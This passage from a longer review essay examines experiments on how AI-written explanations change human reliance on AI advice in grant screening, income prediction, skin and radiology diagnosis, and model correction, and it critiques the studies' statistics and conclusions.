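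Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. A weak project that passes the first screening wastes some of a judge's time, but the judge can still turn it down, while a good project that fails is out of the competition. According to Okoone, the researchers therefore suggest that written reasons might do less harm in fraud detection or quality control, where a cautious decision is often the right one.

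MIT Solve gives a more favourable account. It says that AI help brought reviewers, particularly novices, closer to expert opinion, and that the tool halved screening time in 2025. It also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional projects with high potential. The 2024 ratings show little sign of this on average, since the gap in innovativeness between passed and rejected projects was twice as large with reasons as without AI. Reviewers could still have dismissed a few unusual projects without changing the average.

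### Whether the text replaced checking

The experiment shows that written reasons made people more willing to reject projects on grounds of opinion. It gives much weaker evidence that this happened because people relied on the reasons instead of checking. Clicks and decision times do not show it, and neither Wright nor Okoone describes the measurements behind the 2026 claim. The hypothesis predicts a fall in productive overrides, but the fall itself is not evidence of its cause.

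The reasons might have had the same effect in at least two other ways. They may have been good evidence. A hurried screener can miss a real weakness in an application, and 200 words that point it out may rightly change the decision. The reasons may also have given people a justification for rejection. Interviews with MIT Solve's staff suggest that people tend to give a project the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear reason to reject it. Even a screener who had read the whole application carefully may have had doubts and needed only a respectable reason to act on them.

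The 2025 finding about persuasive reasons has a similar problem. The researchers did not assign persuasive reasons to some submissions and weak ones to others. It is probably easier to write a convincing, consistent case against a poor submission than against a good one, so people may have agreed with the persuasive reasons because those submissions were worse. To separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of quality, researchers have to vary how persuasive the text is while keeping the submission the same.

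### Making the reasons more persuasive

In May, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) published such an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 participants online. Half predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time on the cases from which the researchers drew their examples.

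A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw written reasons in one of three styles. GPT-4o wrote these from the same facts each time, with instructions to explain its prediction neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. The explanations were similar in length and difficulty across the three styles, so the results can't be due to longer texts making people more confident. The words appeared one after another, as in a chatbot, and people could answer only once the text was complete. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each whether they had been right.

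The researchers registered three predictions before collecting data. They expected more persuasive reasons to make people follow the AI more often, to make them less accurate, and to make their confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. None was confirmed. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), and the reasons had no clear effect on how well confidence matched accuracy.

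People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral reasons than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). Mildly persuasive reasons had a similar effect that narrowly missed significance, but extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may not have found the extreme version convincing. It also used exaggerated and manipulative language, so it differed from the other styles in more than persuasiveness.

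The researchers then examined right and wrong predictions separately, an analysis they had not planned in advance. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. With written reasons, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. If the two increases were equal, people had mostly become more willing to accept predictions, as in the screening example, but if the increase was larger for wrong predictions, they had also become worse at spotting errors. The researchers favour the second reading, but the evidence for it is only exploratory.

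About 30 per cent of people who saw only the prediction or saw neutral reasons were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23 per cent of those who saw persuasive reasons. With 80 people in each group, this difference is not statistically significant.

People who saw the extremely persuasive reasons took much longer to answer than the others, and their times varied widely. This fits poorly with the closure hypothesis, under which a persuasive argument settles the question and people should answer sooner after reading it. The timer started only when the whole text was on the screen, but the words appeared far faster than most people read, so some of the extra time could be reading. People may also have spent some of it doubting an overblown argument.

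An earlier study by Martens and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues review, also found that a convincing explanation does not necessarily change people's decisions. Around nine in ten general readers found prose explanations more convincing than the charts and other technical explanations they were based on, but they did not agree with the AI more often.

Together with the screening experiment, these results suggest that calm, ordinary reasons are enough to make people follow an AI more often, and that stronger rhetoric adds little. Both experiments compared text with no text, so neither can separate the effect of a coherent argument from the effect of having any argument. The closure hypothesis concerns coherence, and rhetoric is a poor substitute for it because an exaggerated case can raise new doubts. Kim and colleagues' experiment with inconsistent explanations came closer to isolating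 the effect of coherence.

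## Two medical experiments that point different ways

Most people in the screening and income experiments lacked the specialist knowledge to check the AI's reasons, but two medical studies included people who had it. In one, written reasons led members of the public to agree more with an AI's diagnoses of skin marks, right or wrong, while physicians seemed to resist its mistakes. In the other, radiologists did best when the AI set out its reasoning step by step, and the researchers concluded that this had helped the radiologists catch errors.

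### Judging skin images

The first study is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

The researchers recruited 623 people without medical training and gave them a short guide to recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly.

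Everyone received the AI's diagnosis. One group saw it with only the AI's confidence. The others saw a heat map of the image areas that counted most toward the diagnosis, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short list of written reasons. These reasons were written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, not by the model that made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked it to explain it to a lay person, listing only criteria it was certain of. The reasons therefore always supported the diagnosis and left out any doubts, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

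Half the participants judged each image before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The main results appear to come from the first group.

### More agreement with right and wrong diagnoses

AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The next table gives the change for each kind of help.

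| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paper prints these changes with per cent signs, but they are percentage points. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two, so the first two columns should combine to give the last. For written reasons,

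$$\frac{10 \times 13.4 - 2 \times 21.1}{12} \approx 7.7,$$

which matches the table. A relative change would not add up in this way.

Over 1,200 images, people who saw the AI's written reasons would gain 134 correct answers where the AI was right and lose about 42 where it was wrong. With the diagnosis alone, they would gain 86 and lose about 29. Written reasons produced more correct answers overall because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written reasons would be better than the diagnosis alone only if the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time.

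Accuracy scores count a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. AI help raised people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain was not significant. Most of the benefit was fewer false alarms.

The evidence that written reasons made people miss more errors is weaker than it looks from the 21.1 figure. After the researchers adjusted for age, experience and other differences, people given reasons lost 6.2 more points of accuracy than people given the diagnosis alone when the AI was wrong (p = 0.108), and gained 5.1 more points when it was right (p = 0.183). Neither difference is significant on its own. But with only two possible answers, losing accuracy when the AI is wrong means agreeing with it more often, as does gaining accuracy when it is right. Both differences therefore measure extra agreement with the AI, and their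 sum of 11.3 points is significant (p = 0.032), which supports the claim that written reasons made people agree more with the AI in general.

This resembles the first worked example, where the shift was mostly in the criterion. If people had diagnosed 70 per cent of the images correctly before seeing any advice, both among those the AI got right and among those it got wrong, their d′ would be 0.93 and their criterion −0.33 with the diagnosis alone. With written reasons, d′ would be 0.94 and the criterion −0.50. People would have told right diagnoses from wrong ones about equally well in both groups but accepted more of both when they had reasons to read. The two values of d′ would also be nearly equal if people had started out right on only half of the images that the AI got wrong.

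### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

GPT-4V rarely invented features that were not in the photograph, but more often cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A lay person could confirm the mismatch from the photograph, but could not know how often harmless moles are lopsided too. Checking the reason therefore didn't show them whether the diagnosis was right, just as the opening praise in Fok and Weld's film review example doesn't show how the review ends.

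Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness, though they agreed only moderately. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 12 points more from written reasons than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar images. Poor written reasons evidently convinced people more than poor pictures did. When the AI was wrong, the largest difference was among highly rated explanations, where people given written reasons lost 12 points more than people given heat maps (p = 0.033). These are a few results from many comparisons, so they are suggestive at best.

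Xu and colleagues think written reasons work by giving people a complete story, which is easier to follow than a heat map or a set of comparison images and creates an illusion of understanding. They add that a phrase such as "irregular border" can change how a person sees the photograph. Both ideas are close to the closure hypothesis, but the researchers tested neither.

People's confidence rose by 1.9 points both with written reasons and with the diagnosis alone. This gives the hypothesis little support, because reasons that made the matter feel settled should have raised confidence further. The reasons did seem to make people confident in the wrong cases, since confidence matched accuracy less well with written reasons when the AI was wrong. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published study, reports that people were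 more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them. They may have felt that the matter was settled, but people who trust the AI more would also be surer of answers taken from it.

### Physicians who had little to lose

The second part of the study involved 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average. They had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases to help with spelling. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5 per cent of cases, and one of their diagnoses was right in 16.1 per cent.

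| What physicians saw | First diagnosis right | One of three right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 | +1.8 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 | +2.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 | +2.4 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 | +3.5 |

*Estimated change with AI help, in percentage points.*

Written reasons were associated with the smallest gain in accuracy and the largest gain in confidence. A false feeling of understanding would produce this pattern, but written reasons did not differ significantly from the diagnosis alone for either first diagnoses or confidence. Confidence also matched accuracy better among physicians with written reasons than among physicians without AI, so those who felt surer tended to do better.

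When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of help they got. The researchers conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors because they relied on their own training. Xu told MIT News that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. This resembles Kruglanski's distinction between people who freeze on a view they hold and people who seize on the first one they are offered.

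The accuracy figures can't establish this, because the physicians had almost no accuracy to lose. If they correctly diagnosed 11.5 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong, then copying every wrong diagnosis would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for lay people. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have shown the overreliance in question without losing any accuracy. To measure it, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

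The researchers compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. They called participants who gave right answers only when the AI was right "deferential". The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. But a physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5 per cent of cases right would have had roughly a 75 per cent chance of missing every case that the AI got wrong. The label therefore applies to many people who couldn't make the diagnosis on their own.

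The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice. Among lay people, they started at 65.8 per cent accuracy and the others at 72.5 per cent. To avoid being labelled deferential, a person had to correctly judge at least one of the two cases the AI got wrong, so some of this gap follows from the definition. People who know less may still defer more, as the researchers suggest. An AI could help these people most, but its errors would also mislead them most.

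If anything, the physicians relied on the AI too little. The AI was right in about four out of five cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about one out of three, even with its help. Many seem to have kept their own diagnosis first and added the AI's as a second or third choice.

### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 US radiologists on a task in their own field. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a description of about 55 words and one or two scans for each patient. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, and had no time limit.

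The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The first kind gave one diagnosis in about 63 words, with little or no reasoning. The second listed the five most likely diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, with a sentence or two about each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, that led to a single diagnosis. The last two averaged about 200 words. Unlike the text in the dermatology study, the advice came from the model that made the diagnosis.

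One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and many growths in her liver. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. The step-by-step text went through the long blindness, the mass and the spread to other organs, and ended with this diagnosis. A radiologist could check each of these facts against the description. One step was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the only related detail in the description is that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma.

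| Advice | Right diagnoses by the AI (of 20) | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Followed the AI when right | Followed the AI when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 as first choice, 16 anywhere in the list | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

*The ranges cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations. For lists, following means giving the first diagnosis.*

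Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists who worked alone. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 percentage points (3.2 to 16.3).

Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, and the researchers excluded 13 more for failing an attention check or entering twice. If more of the weaker or busier radiologists dropped out of one group than another, the comparison would be biased. The advantage over working alone shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points when the researchers adjusted for the time people took and the length of the advice and answers.

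### Whether the radiologists caught more errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning for a diagnosis helps physicians identify and correct errors in the AI's advice. But radiologists in their experiment followed the AI's wrong diagnosis 30 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 28 per cent of the time with the short answer, so the longer reasoning did not help them reject more errors. The paper breaks accuracy down by patient only in a supplementary figure.

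It did seem to help compared with the list, which radiologists followed about three-quarters of the time when its first choice was wrong. But both are long explanations, so the comparison shows that some formats do more harm than others, not that having reasons is better than having none.

Most of the advantage over the short answer must have come from cases that the AI got right. A radiologist who follows a right diagnosis is also right. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed right diagnoses at least 90.8 per cent of the time, and the AI was right about 80 per cent of the cases. With the short answer, they followed right diagnoses at most 90.1 per cent of the time, and the AI was right about 75 per cent. The number of correct answers per 100 cases that came from following right advice was therefore

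$$0.80 \times 90.8 \approx 72.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.75 \times 90.1 \approx 67.6.$$

This difference is at least 5 of the total 7.2 points. Most of it arose because the model diagnosed one more patient correctly when it had to reason step by step.

A similar calculation shows that radiologists in the step-by-step group often replaced a wrong AI diagnosis with another wrong one. The researchers say that the AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so this group must have been right on fewer than 80 cases in 100. About 73 of those correct diagnoses came from following correct advice, which leaves at most 7 from the 20 cases that the AI got wrong. The radiologists rejected the AI's diagnosis in about 14 of those 20, so at least six or seven of these rejections must have ended in another wrong diagnosis.

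In one of two checks on whether better advice explained their result, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer (p = 0.016). The reasoning may therefore have helped beyond the AI's extra correct diagnosis, perhaps by persuading radiologists to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted.

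A further analysis included only cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy on these was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 per cent with the list, 89.6 per cent with the short answer and 77.6 per cent without AI. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Such high scores imply that the AI was right in nearly all of these cases, so this analysis cannot show how well people catch errors.

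The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the reasoning steps. They followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0 per cent) as when it did not (90.8 per cent). They may have judged the diagnosis directly from the scan and description, or found the mistakes too minor to matter.

### Why the list of alternatives did worst

When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses accepted it more than twice as often as those who saw one. The closure hypothesis predicts the opposite, because several possible answers should keep the question open. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* proposed AI agents that disagree for this reason, and doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one idea too early.

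Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list made radiologists feel it covered every possibility. They cite research finding that people tend not to notice when a cause is missing from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a problem down into possible causes. A radiologist who sees five named diseases may choose among them and not think of a sixth.

On this account, the list also caused closure, but it ended the search for other diagnoses rather than the search for evidence. The sample output makes this plausible because it explained why each lower-ranked disease fitted the patient less well than the first. A radiologist who read it saw the alternatives considered and dismissed, but did not see the best case for each. An experiment could separate the effects of these two kinds of explanation by giving some doctors a ranked list with reasons for rejecting the lower choices and others the best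 case for every disease in the list.

Other explanations are possible. The list was wrong about different patients than the other two kinds of advice were, and its errors may have been harder to spot. The list's first choice was wrong for seven patients, and the step-by-step reasoning was wrong for four.

### Expertise and reasons that people can check

The two studies differ in several ways besides their participants' expertise, and those differences could also explain the contrast in results. The studies therefore don't establish that explanations mislead lay people and help experts.

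| | Lay people | Primary care physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between melanoma and a harmless mole | Name a skin disease from a photograph | Name a disease from a description and scans |
| Source of the written reasons | A second model, which justified the diagnosis | A second model, which justified the diagnosis | The model that made the diagnosis |
| Measure of missed errors | Loss of accuracy | Loss of accuracy | Share who followed the AI |
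| Result when the AI was wrong | 21 points lost with reasons, 15 without | No clear loss, but little to lose | 30% followed step-by-step reasoning, about 28% the short answer |

The same amount of deference reduces accuracy much more in the lay task than in the radiology task. People in the lay task choose between two diagnoses, so they correct the AI by rejecting its answer. A radiologist who rejects a diagnosis still has to find the right one, so radiologists can reject wrong advice without becoming more accurate.

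The radiologists were more experienced than the primary care physicians but still followed most of the wrong first choices in the lists. Radiologists working on cases in their own specialty had much the same results as radiologists in general. Compared with using no AI, they gained 13.0 points with step-by-step reasoning and no significant amount with the list.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with both predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless marks, was 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists and worsened those of 20. The average gain was modest and does not show that explanations reliably help experts.

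Anyone could tell that a path through a maze wall was wrong, but judging a medical reason takes training. A lay person can see that a mole is lopsided, but a dermatologist also knows how much that matters. The same explanation may therefore be easy for an expert to check and impossible for a lay person. This would explain why written reasons made lay people agree more often with both right and wrong diagnoses. It does not explain the radiologists' results, since step-by-step reasoning gave them more to check than the short answer but did not lead them to reject more errors.

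### Where closure could have shown itself

Neither experiment recorded what people looked at or when they stopped looking. The photographs came without the patient's age or history, and people could not examine the patient or order a test. They had little else to check, so they had little opportunity to stop checking too soon.

Each study collected answers that could have shown more directly whether explanations reduce checking. The primary care physicians said whether they would refer the patient to a dermatologist, ask for a biopsy, do both or do neither. A physician who considers the matter settled has less reason to refer or ask for a biopsy. Fewer referrals when the AI gave written reasons would therefore be evidence that the reasons made physicians treat the matter as settled, especially if the drop occurred among patients the AI had misdiagnosed. The main results do not include these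 answers. In the radiology study, some of the radiologists without AI said they had looked things up on the internet. Comparing how often each group did so would have shown whether reasons replaced that kind of checking.

The researchers did not measure the need for cognitive closure either. The dermatology team gave physicians and students three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Those who did better were less likely to be classed as deferential. The puzzles measure whether someone reconsiders an obvious answer, which is related to both the need for closure and the willingness to think hard, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

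### Judging before or after seeing the AI

The dermatology study also varied whether people judged first or saw the AI's advice first, which should matter if Kruglanski is right. After both rounds, the two groups were about equally accurate, differing by half a point among lay people (p = 0.650) and 2 points among physicians (p = 0.572).

Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and describe their results as clear evidence for this. They rely on the share of participants labelled deferential. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but the increase was not significant with any of the four kinds of help. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written reasons. Each condition had about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of around four people. The label is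 also a poor measure of deference in physicians.

The comparison also mixes the effect of judging first with the effect of having the AI's advice on the screen. People who judged first could see the advice when they gave their final answer, while people who saw the AI first answered after the advice had disappeared. The second group had to rely on memory, which may have weakened the influence of the advice.

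Spitzer and colleagues nearly recommend the opposite. They cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did little if given afterwards. They therefore suggest that AI explanations may work best early on. Their own experiment did not test this, because the radiologists gave only one answer for each case.

Each recommendation could be right for different cases. Doctors who have already settled on a diagnosis will resist the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. Early advice is useful when the AI is usually right and the doctor is often wrong, as with the primary care physicians, and risky when the doctor could have caught the error alone. The forcing experiments also had mixed results, since answering first helped with the meals and backfired with the students.

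## Correcting the system and feeling in control of it

A radiologist who rejects an AI's wrong diagnosis protects one patient, but the AI will make the same mistake about the next patient with the same signs unless somebody reports the error and the developers act on the report. Suppose a lender's AI wrongly refuses 1 in every 50 applicants over debts they have already repaid. If the lender handles 5,000 applications a month, the AI wrongly refuses 100 people. A loan officer who overrides one of these refusals helps only that applicant, while correcting the model could help all 100.

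To correct a system, people need effective control, which is the power to change what the system does. Felt control is the sense that they caused an outcome. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button may have some felt control but has no effective control.

Under the closure hypothesis, explanations could reduce correction in two ways. People who find a reason satisfying may see nothing they want to correct, or they may already feel so in control that they never look for a way to change the system. But people may also correct too little for a reason unrelated to closure. Reporting an error takes the loan officer time, and most of the benefit goes to applicants she will never meet.

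### Wanting to fix a weak model

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 online participants, on whether explanations make people want to fix a model. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email with a model that labelled messages as hockey or baseball. They reviewed 20 messages and then said whether they would use the model.

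The researchers trained the model on 16 emails in the first experiment and 200 in the second, and it was right 76.5 and 94.4 per cent of the time, respectively. Half the participants saw the three words in each message that had counted most towards the label. Some participants could give no feedback, some could confirm or correct each label, and others could name the three words that the model should have used. Each combination of explanation and feedback had about 30 people. The table gives results for the weaker model.

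| Feedback people could give | Would be frustrated: no explanation | Would be frustrated: explanation | Expected the model to fix an earlier mistake: no explanation | Expected the model to fix an earlier mistake: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 63% | 43% |
| Correct the label | 27% | 62% | 80% | 86% |
| Name the important words | 23% | 48% | 90% | 73% |

Explanations made people more frustrated with the weak model and less willing to trust or use it. Many complained about the highlighted words, which were often poor clues to the sport. These explanations were too bad for the result to settle the question, as were the maze paths that ran through walls.

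People wanted to be able to give feedback whether or not they saw explanations. They rated its importance at 6.4 out of 7 for the weak model and 6.3 for the strong one. The closure hypothesis predicts that explanations would lower these ratings, which had plenty of room to fall but little room to rise. The strong model is the better test, because its explanations mostly made sense. People who saw them felt they understood the model better, although the difference was only just significant, and they wanted to give feedback as much as people who saw no explanations.

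However, agreeing that feedback is important takes little effort. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that their ratings don't show how often people would correct a model in practice.

The experiments suggest that people might also not correct an AI because they expect it to improve without their help. Of the 60 people who could not give the weak model feedback, 47 per cent expected it to improve anyway, and 28 per cent thought it would learn from its own mistakes. Only 13 per cent said that it had nothing to learn from. Explanations did not significantly change how much improvement people expected. In the first row of the table, fewer people expected the model to fix its mistake if they had seen the words it relied on, but the difference was only about six people.

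### Feedback that repeats the AI's reasons

After the experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to the model and measured the change in accuracy. Twenty corrected labels raised the weak model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on average, and the suggested words raised it by 9.7 points. The strong model gained 0.7 and 1.4 points, respectively. The gains from people who had seen explanations and people who had not differed by no more than 0.2 points.

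They did give different feedback, though. Each person who suggested words named about 60 in total. With the weak model, 28 per cent of these matched the model's own top words if the person had seen explanations, and 21 per cent if not. With the strong model, the figures were 52 and 40 per cent. Explanations therefore led each person to name about four more words that matched the weak model's, or about seven more that matched the strong model's.

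In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Buck, Knehr and colleagues, 2025), participants gave feedback on an image classifier's predictions, and a random half also saw explanations. Those who saw explanations were more engaged with the task, which is evidence against the idea that explanations stop people from thinking. But the reasons they gave in their feedback were more like the AI's, to a degree that varied with their confidence. The explanations seem to have changed how people corrected the classifier without making them correct it less.

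Redirected feedback can be a problem if the AI's reasons are bad. For example, a classifier might recognise boats by the water around them. A person asked which part of the picture matters would normally mark the hull. If the water is already highlighted, the person may mark both, and the developers will train the classifier on a "correction" that confirms its mistake. But if the AI's reasons are good, feedback that resembles them is right. The strong email model had better words to copy, which may be why people copied more of them. To find out whether explanations make feedback worse, researchers would have to compare how often people repeat the AI's good reasons and its bad ones.

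Kruglanski's theory could account for this result, since he holds that people who want closure come up with fewer rival explanations. But anchoring on the highlighted words would produce the same result, and so would trying to save effort by starting from someone else's list.

Some evidence suggests that explanations help people correct a model. Smith-Renner and colleagues describe EluciDebug, a system by Todd Kulesza and colleagues that showed people which words had decided a label and let them change those words' importance. Its users understood the model better and corrected its mistakes better than people whose version had neither feature, so the improvement may have come from the controls rather than the explanations.

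### When everyone sees the explanation

Two more recent studies show how well people correct an AI when correcting it is their job. Every participant saw explanations, so the studies can't show whether explanations increase or reduce correction.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, studied whether the order in which people see a model's mistakes affects their feedback. Earlier research had suggested that people who see an AI succeed at first come to rely on it too much. In two experiments with 713 people, participants saw blurred photographs that each contained a face, with a box around the region that had supposedly led a model to detect it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, without using a model.

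In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were right. Of the 16 misplaced ones, half missed the face entirely and half overlapped it by a quarter, so someone who corrected them all perfectly would still have overlapped their original positions by 12.5 per cent on average. The participants' boxes overlapped the misplaced ones by 18 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the original box was right, so people corrected most of the errors.

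The order in which people saw the model's mistakes made little difference. On difficult photographs where the model's box was misplaced, the boxes of people who had seen most of the mistakes early overlapped the model's by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the others. All the groups trusted the model equally. In the second experiment, participants did two sessions with a five-second wait between them, during which the model was supposedly learning from users' feedback. The number of mistakes the model made in the first session had no effect on how much participants agreed with it in the second.

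These results don't quite fit Kruglanski's theory. A six-second limit should raise the need for cognitive closure, and people who want closure should form a view of the model early and keep it. But the limit was the same for everyone, and participants had little chance to stop checking, because they had to respond to every box and the face was in the same picture.

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, hoped that practice at correcting explanations would teach people when to trust an AI. They asked 234 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered once on their own, then again after seeing the AI's answer with ten words highlighted. The AI judged 80 per cent of the reviews correctly.

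Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They adjusted the highlights, said whether the AI's answer was right, and then learned what they had missed. The AI was wrong about half of these eight reviews, and half of the explanations were uninformative. The fourth group, the control, judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

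The researchers used two measures of reliance, which look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

$$\text{reliance on the AI} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{own first answer wrong, AI right}}, \qquad \text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{own first answer right, AI wrong}}.$$

A perfect user would score 1 on both. The next table shows the results for the groups that did the debugging.

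| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Reliance on the AI when it was right | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Self-reliance when the AI was wrong | 0.64 | 0.61 |

After debugging, people took less of the AI's good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the other changes were not. The researchers think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it, and reliance fell most clearly in the group that saw the worst examples first. Participants already underrated the AI, guessing that it had been right on 5.8 reviews in 10 when it had been right on 8.

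The debugging may not have caused the decline in reliance. When He and colleagues compared the changes across all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant difference. Sessions lasted about 51 minutes instead of the expected 30, so people may have got tired.

Even if the debugging did lower reliance, it isn't clear that people who correct an AI generally trust it less. In a 2020 study that Pesenti and colleagues review, people who could correct a face detector trusted it less and thought it was less accurate. But in Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, the chance to give feedback raised trust in the weak model, although people who suggested words also rated it as less accurate. Looking for errors may make people notice more of them, while expecting the model to improve may make the errors easier to forgive.

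### Where a sense of control comes from

Psychologists call the feeling of control the sense of agency. They can ask people about it or measure it indirectly. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that people perceive a movement and its effect as closer together in time when the movement is voluntary than when the researchers trigger it by stimulating the brain magnetically. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) describes this result, known as intentional binding. Many researchers now treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign that people feel they caused the effect.

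According to one theory, people work out whether they caused something by comparing what they intended with what happened. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) reviews the evidence for this theory and cites a study suggesting that subliminal cues can give people a false sense of having caused an outcome. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the sense of having caused an outcome weakens when actions don't have their intended effects or when unintended effects occur.

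People can intend the same action at several levels. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes distal intentions, which are general plans, from proximal intentions, which apply to the situation at hand, and motor intentions, which guide the movement itself. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of someone who plans to get a pen from their desk, picks out a particular pen and then reaches for it.

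Pacherie also proposes separate senses of motor, situational and rational control. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) draws on this distinction to model a sense of control for artificial agents. A passenger in a self-driving car has no motor control, but might keep some sense of rational control if the car does what the passenger would have had reason to do. An explanation could strengthen that sense by supplying the reason.

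### Felt control in a simulated car

*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, reports an experiment on this idea in a driving simulation. Participants either controlled the car themselves or had an AI assist them. Some received no explanation of the AI's choices, while others received a proximal explanation, a distal one or both. In Pacherie's scheme, a proximal explanation might be "braking for a cyclist", and a distal one "taking the quieter route to arrive safely". The researchers also varied whether the AI's choices conflicted with participants' intentions. They measured felt control by asking participants and by intentional binding.

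People reported feeling less in control when the AI assisted them. Explanations partly restored their sense of control, especially when they got both kinds of explanation. But explanations helped less when participants had stated an intention and the outcome went against it.

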